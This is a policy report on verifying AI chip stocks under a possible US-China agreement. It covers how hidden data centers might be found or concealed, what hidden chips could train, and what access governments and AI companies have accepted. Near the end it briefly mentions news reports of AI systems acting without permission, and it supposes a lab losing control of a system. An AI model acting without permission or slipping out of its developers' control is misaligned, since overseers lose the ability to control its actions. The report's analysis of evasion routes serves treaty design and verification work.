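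Strider's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) identified more than 750 exaflops of projected computing capacity in China, well above official targets and equal to about 760,000 H100s if the figure refers to 16-bit operations. The figure is weak evidence of the actual stock, because Strider sells intelligence about such risks and a planned data center may never receive all its chips. The report also found that 88 of the 856 organizations involved had ties to the Chinese military, the defense industry or organizations under US sanctions. Inspectors would probably have the most trouble getting into the buildings of those 88.

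### Finding undeclared data centers

If a state leaves chips out of its declaration, other states have to find the buildings that hold them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, judge that satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. According to Scher and Thiergart, satellite images are unlikely to show whether a data center holds AI chips and may not even distinguish it from other industrial buildings. Cooling equipment is the most useful sign.

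Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had used satellite images, permits and company documents to locate sites holding about 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. That percentage understates what governments could find, because Epoch AI looked only for large sites and used public sources. But the data centers in question mostly had no reason to hide.

Infrared images can add evidence of use, since a data center running day and night may stay within a narrow temperature range while the buildings around it warm and cool. But ordinary data centers show the same pattern, and a state could put its chips inside a factory that already gives off heat.

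Power use is a weaker clue at small sites. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. They cite an estimate that about 500 data centers worldwide already have more than 10 megawatts, so a state could hide the chips in one of them without building a new power line. Small sites can also power more compute each year, because chips perform about 1.6 times as many operations per watt as they did the year before. At that rate, a 10-megawatt site that can power 10,000 H100-equivalents now could power about 25,600 in two years. Satellites might still detect every site above 10 megawatts, but the smaller sites they missed could hold much more compute than they can today.

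Moving a data center underwater would hide its heat but make it much harder to build and repair. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) considers a site with 100,000 H100s, which would need 150 to 200 megawatts, and finds that heat sensors would probably miss it except in shallow, calm water. Construction would be easier to notice, since perhaps only 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the power cables. Repairs would be a constant difficulty, given that Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s was unexpectedly interrupted about every three hours. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would more likely hide its chips underground or in a disguised building on land.

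Investigators can use supplier records to identify chip owners even when they can't see the building. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.1 million to China and the rest to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Investigators who know the owner may still not find the site, though. Records are also less useful for smaller sites, because a data center with 500 chips can use equipment that many businesses buy, while one with 100,000 needs unusual quantities of transformers and cooling equipment.

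Whistleblowers can expose a site of any size, but the chance that someone reports it depends on how many people know about it. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, not including many of the people who built and maintained the data centers. If each person in a secret project independently had a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year would be 87 percent with 200 people and 18 percent with 20. A government would choose loyal people and watch them, which would make a report less likely. AI could reduce the chance further by doing work that now requires more people.

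### Tracking chips or searching for sites

Scher and Thiergart consider tracking chips more reliable than searching for data centers, partly because so few factories can make the chips. They think a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips if it could get the chips. Inspecting every data center would also expose sensitive government systems that contain no AI chips. They still recommend monitoring data center construction.

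Their argument is strongest for chips that have not yet left the factory. Smuggled chips and chips from unrecorded Chinese production are already untracked, and watching factories from now on will not reveal where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten reach a similar conclusion. They expect that as smaller sites became dangerous, the search for hidden sites would fail first, while chip tracking would keep working. If tracking succeeded, though, states would need to search thoroughly only once, at the start.

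Baker and colleagues would also track chips from factory to destruction. They add whistleblower programs, national intelligence and interviews with staff, each of which could expose a hidden site even if the tracking failed. They treat satellite images and supplier records as supplements, because a determined state could evade both. Evasion can still create new risks of discovery. A government that hid a data center underwater to avoid satellites might have to hire one of the few companies with the right experience, and an employee there could reveal the site.

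This redundancy is useful because a treaty would begin with an incomplete inventory. It would be less valuable if the same precautions defeated several methods at once. For example, a security service that kept employees from speaking to inspectors would probably also make it harder for foreign spies to recruit them.

A supplement to AI Futures Project's Plan A estimates that if both sides were competent and China began diverting chips a year before a deal, it could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute (an 80 percent range) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The estimate does not account for the chance that someone would discover China's project later. A reader quotes these figures in the discussion of the post *additional research for plan a*.

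This median is more than twice Epoch AI's estimate of past smuggling because Plan A's deal starts in 2029, when the world should have far more chips. The whole range falls within the 1.5 percent that the plan's tracking target leaves out. The estimate depends heavily on judgment, and the post says team members had different intuitions about covert projects and were still substantially uncertain.

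### What hidden chips could train

The number of hidden chips that a treaty can tolerate depends on how long they would need for a forbidden training run:

time = operations in the run / (number of chips × operations per second × share of that speed achieved)

The table shows how long a training run would take on hidden stocks of different sizes if their owner could connect all the chips. It assumes that an H100 can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and that a training run achieves half that speed. The 2025 draft treaty's figures are based on an effective speed about twice as high.

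| Hidden H100s | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 5 × 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.6 months | 6.3 years | 32 years |
| 8,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 4 years |
| 50,000 | 5 days | 46 days | 7.6 months |
| 660,000 | 8 hours | 3.5 days | 17.5 days |

The last row uses Epoch AI's median estimate of all the chips smuggled through 2025. No single project is likely to control all those chips, but a project with 50,000 could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations between two quarterly inspections. A whole project would take longer than these times, because the developer would also need compute for experiments and failed attempts.

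How quickly 8,000 missing chips could train a leading model depends on whether training takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations or 10²⁶. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. Negotiators who assumed 5 × 10²⁶ would think they had four years to find a hidden project using those chips, but they would have less than ten months if 10²⁶ is enough.

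Better algorithms would reduce that time further. Scher and Thiergart used a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), put the improvement at about sixfold. Suppose negotiators want any hidden project to need at least a year to match what a run of 10²⁶ operations can achieve today. They could then tolerate at most these numbers of hidden H100s:

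| | Threefold progress a year | Sixfold progress a year |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 6,300 | 6,300 |
| After one year | 2,100 | 1,060 |
| After two years | 700 | 176 |
| After three years | 235 | 29 |

After two years, even the slower rate would bring the number well below what satellites can reliably detect. After three years, the faster rate would bring it close to the draft treaty's limit of 16. These rates may not last, and some improvements may not work on a few dozen chips. A hidden project would also have to get the improvements from published research, espionage or its own experiments.

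The declared projects would improve too. Scher and Thiergart note that actors with much more compute may stay ahead if everyone has access to the same algorithms. This supports Plan A's greater tolerance for missing chips. A reply in the discussion of *additional research for plan a* explains that algorithms spread to covert projects but compute does not, so the plan lets declared projects add compute while restricting algorithmic progress. If the world had 200 million H100-equivalents, a hidden stock of 1.5 million would be only 0.75 percent of the total, but at the speed assumed here it could perform 5 × 10²⁶ operations in about eight days.

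Baker and colleagues doubt that any regime could indefinitely prevent everyone from reaching a fixed level of AI capability. They see verification as a way to oversee the most advanced systems while societies prepare defenses against what smaller projects will be able to do later. On that view, negotiators should judge a registry by how much time it gives societies to prepare.

### Training across many sites

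A state could split its hidden chips among several buildings. Scher and Thiergart describe a training run that uses 20 data centers with 5,000 H100s each, or 100,000 chips in total. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts and be too small for satellites to detect reliably. At the speed assumed in the tables, the chips could perform 5 × 10²⁶ operations in about 116 days, or about 150 days if the slower connections between sites increased the time by 30 percent.

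Google has trained Gemini models across several data centers, but fast private links connected them. Researchers have developed methods that let distant sites exchange data less often, and in 2024 Scher and Thiergart expected these methods to become practical for large training runs. They think a government that wanted to break an agreement could easily afford an extra cost of 30 percent.

Splitting the chips makes the project harder to see from above but creates more opportunities for someone to expose it. If each of the 20 sites had an independent 5 percent chance of exposure within a year, the chance that at least one would be exposed is 64 percent. The sites would also need to be connected to each other, so investigators who found one might be able to trace the rest. If they could not, the other 19 sites would still have 95,000 chips.

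A developer could also split a forbidden run across chips rented from declared data centers. A chip registry would show all of these chips in their declared places, so inspectors would need evidence of how customers used them. Seferis and Fist argue in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that cloud companies could probably detect customers who divide or modify their work to avoid regulation. This would help against a private developer, but much less against a government that could order its cloud companies not to report them.

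## What governments and AI companies have accepted so far

By early December 2026, neither the United States nor China had publicly offered to let the other count its AI chips. They had agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other about serious incidents. Two American AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, had let outside evaluators look closely at their work. These actions are more direct evidence of what access is politically possible than any design study, but the evidence can go out of date within weeks.

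### Three summits in one year

President Trump and President Xi met in Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry then announced that they had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit covers aircraft, beef and critical minerals but does not mention AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, however, said that the two countries would "set up a protocol" to keep AI models away from nonstate actors, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump Wraps China Visit*.

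Xi paid a state visit to Washington in September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the official Chinese list of results, which includes a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and a "communication channel for AI incidents." ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical commitments from the White House, which called the technology "super intelligence," the term Trump prefers. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), found no major breakthroughs in the summit.

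The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. According to the Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi called for coordination against the security risks of AI and said it must always remain under human control. Trump named super intelligence, along with farm products and energy, as an area for more cooperation. The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). The Chinese account does not mention this agreement, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how it would work.

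None of these official texts and statements on AI mentions verification, chip declarations or inspectors. The September list is detailed enough to include two giant pandas for Zoo Atlanta, so the leaders would probably have announced a right to inspect if they had agreed on one.

The same silence is much weaker evidence of what the two governments discussed or would accept. Suppose there was a 10 percent chance that they had privately discussed chip inspections, and a 90 percent chance that they would have kept any such talks out of the public texts. The silence would then lower the first chance only from 10 percent to about 9. In May the White House said nothing about AI, but it confirmed the dialogue in writing four months later, so its silence was not a refusal.

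### Warnings and inspections

The incident channel addresses a fear that both governments share. American and Chinese security experts warned before the September summit that an AI system might interfere with a nuclear command network and leave one government only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked it, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Both sides would then gain from a quick and honest warning.

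A government that sends a warning through the channel decides what to include, whereas inspectors can choose which chips to check. If a Chinese or American laboratory lost control of an AI system in a data center with 5,000 undeclared chips, its government could warn the other about the system without mentioning the chips. The channel gives the other government no right to visit the site or ask for its records.

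Two months after the leaders announced the alert channel, there was still no public statement on who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The governments also planned to exchange best practices for testing advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). That would resemble the limited sharing that the Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends, in which each side explains how it looks for dangerous capabilities. Neither the channel nor the exchange would require officials to enter a data center.

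The United States and the Soviet Union set up their nuclear hotline in June 1963, weeks before they signed a test ban without on-site inspections. The hotline may have helped the two governments get used to dealing with each other, but American inspectors did not enter Soviet missile bases until 1988, under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. AI is developing so quickly that a similar 25-year delay would be far too long for a chip agreement.

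### Why the two governments hold back

Neither government appears to have responded publicly to a proposal for chip inspectors. The best guide to their likely objections is what they have said about slowing AI, international rules and each other.

The United States and China each suspect that a slowdown would mainly help the other. Before the September summit, Trump dismissed fears that AI could threaten human survival as a "sick conspiracy" to give China an advantage. Chinese leaders and state-backed media accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of "fearmongering" to give the United States an advantage. Bessent said after Shenzhen that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. These statements fit the earlier argument that the country in the lead and the country behind it want different things from monitoring.

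Some people in China may also draw a different lesson from nuclear history than Western researchers do. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), a columnist recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing how the United States and the Soviet Union gradually built up nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." This is one remark by an unnamed person, but it suggests that arms control precedents may not reassure China.

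The clearest recent statement on sovereignty came from Trump in Shenzhen, where, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), he opposed global regulation that could constrain AI. An international inspectorate would be hard to reconcile with that position, though a bilateral registry might be easier. In its official texts, China asks for "respect, fairness, and reciprocity," which would at least rule out one-way inspections.

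Both sides also have reasons to worry about security. The White House has accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology (The Star, *Beijing says China, US should work together to promote AI governance*, 2026). Former US officials have defended the AI dialogue on the grounds that it would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). This argument may help persuade skeptics in Washington, but Chinese officials can also read it, and if they think talks expose their weaknesses, they will probably fear inspections even more.

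Export controls add to the mistrust. The Commerce Department tightened its rules on China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the disputes over AI chips remained open. China already objects to tracking features in American chips, and it would have further reason to object to a registry if Washington could use the entries to find smuggled chips and punish their suppliers.

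Weak institutions could prevent an agreement even if both leaders wanted one. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither government has a body with both the expertise to evaluate advanced models and the authority to act on the results. An earlier AI dialogue, held in Geneva in 2024, did not continue after the administration changed in Washington. Asia Society says this was mainly because the diplomats and White House staff who ran it lacked technical capacity and authority over the models. It expects the new talks to produce a set of modest arrangements rather than a single arms control treaty, and to take at least one to two years to do so.

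Counting chips does not require judging what a model can do, so the shortage of expertise should matter less for it. The Bureau of Industry and Security already checks exported chips and escorts chemical weapons inspectors. But someone with enough authority would still have to make the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies accept visits to their data centers.

Positions can change quickly. In the weeks before the September summit, an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned over the dangers of superintelligence, and news outlets covered several incidents in which AI systems had acted without permission. ChinaTechNews.com reports that both governments then softened their language. A more serious incident might make inspections acceptable to leaders who reject them today. But if one side suspected the other of causing it, inspections could become less acceptable. As happened in Iran, a military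 threat can also quickly close sites that inspectors used to visit.

### What a deal might need

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will not accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to encourage a deal that binds both sides.

Such pressure could leave China worse off without a deal, which in Coe and Vaynman's model would make cheating easier to deter. But it would not reduce what inspectors could learn, and a government under threat has more reason to fear that its rival will use that information against it. In Iran, sanctions relief secured access for inspectors only temporarily.

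The threat also has to concern something China needs. Bessent said Chinese buyers had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips because China was building its own supply, though he thought China was probably many years behind. If he is right, American chips still give Washington some leverage, but less each year as Chinese production improves.

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that an agreement could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Each side would still need good evidence that the other had applied the brakes, and two groups of experts have described how verification might provide that evidence.

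The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board says in a 2025 brief that the amount and location of compute can be verified now or soon. The brief describes a reporting system in which developers would notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model. Companies that rent out chips would check for that notice before giving a developer access to large amounts of compute. This would suit the many developers that rent chips, but it would miss those that own their data centers. A government could also order a domestic cloud company to cooperate with a secret project.

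The board also suggests neutral data centers that the parties would build and guard together. These would allow sensitive checks without foreign visits to each country's own sites, but they could not show how many chips those sites held. The brief calls the reporting system technologically feasible but does not discuss its political problems, except to warn that states might see verification as too intrusive in their domestic affairs. Baker, Brundage, Harack, Scher and Trager all took part in the expert discussion behind the brief, so the brief is not independent support for their designs. It represents only the board's views, and UN member states have not adopted it.

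The other group published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) on November 24, five days after the Shenzhen meeting. Its twelve authors include Chinese, American and other researchers. They examine how to turn broad goals for AI into concrete claims that someone can check, and discuss three approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. A chip registry with inspectors seems to combine oversight with infrastructure. They also consider how the two countries could develop verification methods that both would trust, which matters because each side would suspect a camera or chip reader that the other had built alone.

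The paper is the best sign so far that specialists in both countries can discuss verification in the same terms, but it does not commit either government. Shih and colleagues write that some methods are more mature than others and that finding acceptable arrangements will require more research, testing and contact with public authorities and industry. Officials can borrow ideas from such work without having to propose them first, so the paper may influence the official talks before any communiqué mentions verification.

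### What AI companies have offered

On July 28, 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers signed the Pacing the Frontier letter, which asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing the frontier of automated AI development, according to amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. The letter implies that governments should be able to arrange a coordinated slowdown. In September, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI went further and called for slower development, as Goldstein and Salib note. Amodei argued that regulation would require cooperation with China, but warned that China must not become the dominant AI power.

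Asking for verification tools is a much smaller commitment than opening a data center to inspectors. The signatories could support research without accepting foreign inspectors, and a company may favor a slowdown partly because it expects the rules to bind its competitors. Even two American companies found mutual access difficult. *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models. Customers could already use those models, so the tests would probably have revealed less than a visit to the data centers where the companies train new ones.

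Both companies have since given outside evaluators more access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access similar to employees'. The company compared them to examiners who work inside a bank. It can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

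OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, and described them in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. A chip inspectorate could accept redactions of customer names or network designs, but it could not let the host redact the number of missing chips or delay the result until the host had replaced them.

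The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress with one Republican backer, would require AI companies to host government evaluators and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The draft shows that some legislators consider resident inspectors acceptable, but Congress has not passed it.

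American officials already examine some models with the companies' consent. Asia Society reports that the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a Top Secret environment since April 2024. A June 2026 executive order encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to their most capable models before release, but developers may decline.

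### From a chosen evaluator to a foreign inspector

Anthropic and OpenAI have let outside evaluators see sensitive work and have kept operating. An evaluator who studies an unreleased model may learn how the company trained it, while an inspector who reads serial numbers in a bare room learns almost nothing about training. If companies objected only to the amount of information they reveal, they should find a chip count easier to accept.

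But companies also care who receives the information. Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators, negotiated the terms, and can decline to renew the agreements. If an American evaluator leaked a secret, the company could sue in an American court. A foreign inspector might work for a rival government and take home whatever they remembered. The company would have little say in who came, and the US government would have to enforce the visit.

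The U.S. government may be stricter than the companies. Asia Society reports that the Commerce Department used export rules in 2026 to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model. A government that restricts foreigners' use of a model will probably hesitate to let Chinese officials inspect the data center that runs it. Chip inspectors would not need to use any model, but a treaty might have to exempt them from other security rules.

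US evaluators alone can't verify American compute on China's behalf. In June 2026, officials reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the main US government body that tests AI models, to pause publication of its evaluations. A Chinese official could reasonably ask whether Washington would also withhold an embarrassing chip count. METR is more independent of the government, but it is an American organization that works under agreements with the companies it examines. Beijing would want its own inspectors present, or at least inspectors from a body whose staff and methods it had helped choose.

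There is less evidence about Chinese companies. Asia Society finds that Beijing still has no body with clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier AI. China's government may be able to order a company to admit inspectors more easily than Washington can, but that is little evidence of whether it would want to.

An industry's acceptance of domestic inspectors has not reliably predicted whether it would accept foreign ones. American regulators had long inspected both chemical plants and drug factories, but the chemical industry's trade association supported visits by foreign inspectors, while drug companies opposed them. AI companies have already asked for verification tools, so governments have an opportunity to involve them in designing a chip count before anyone proposes a treaty.
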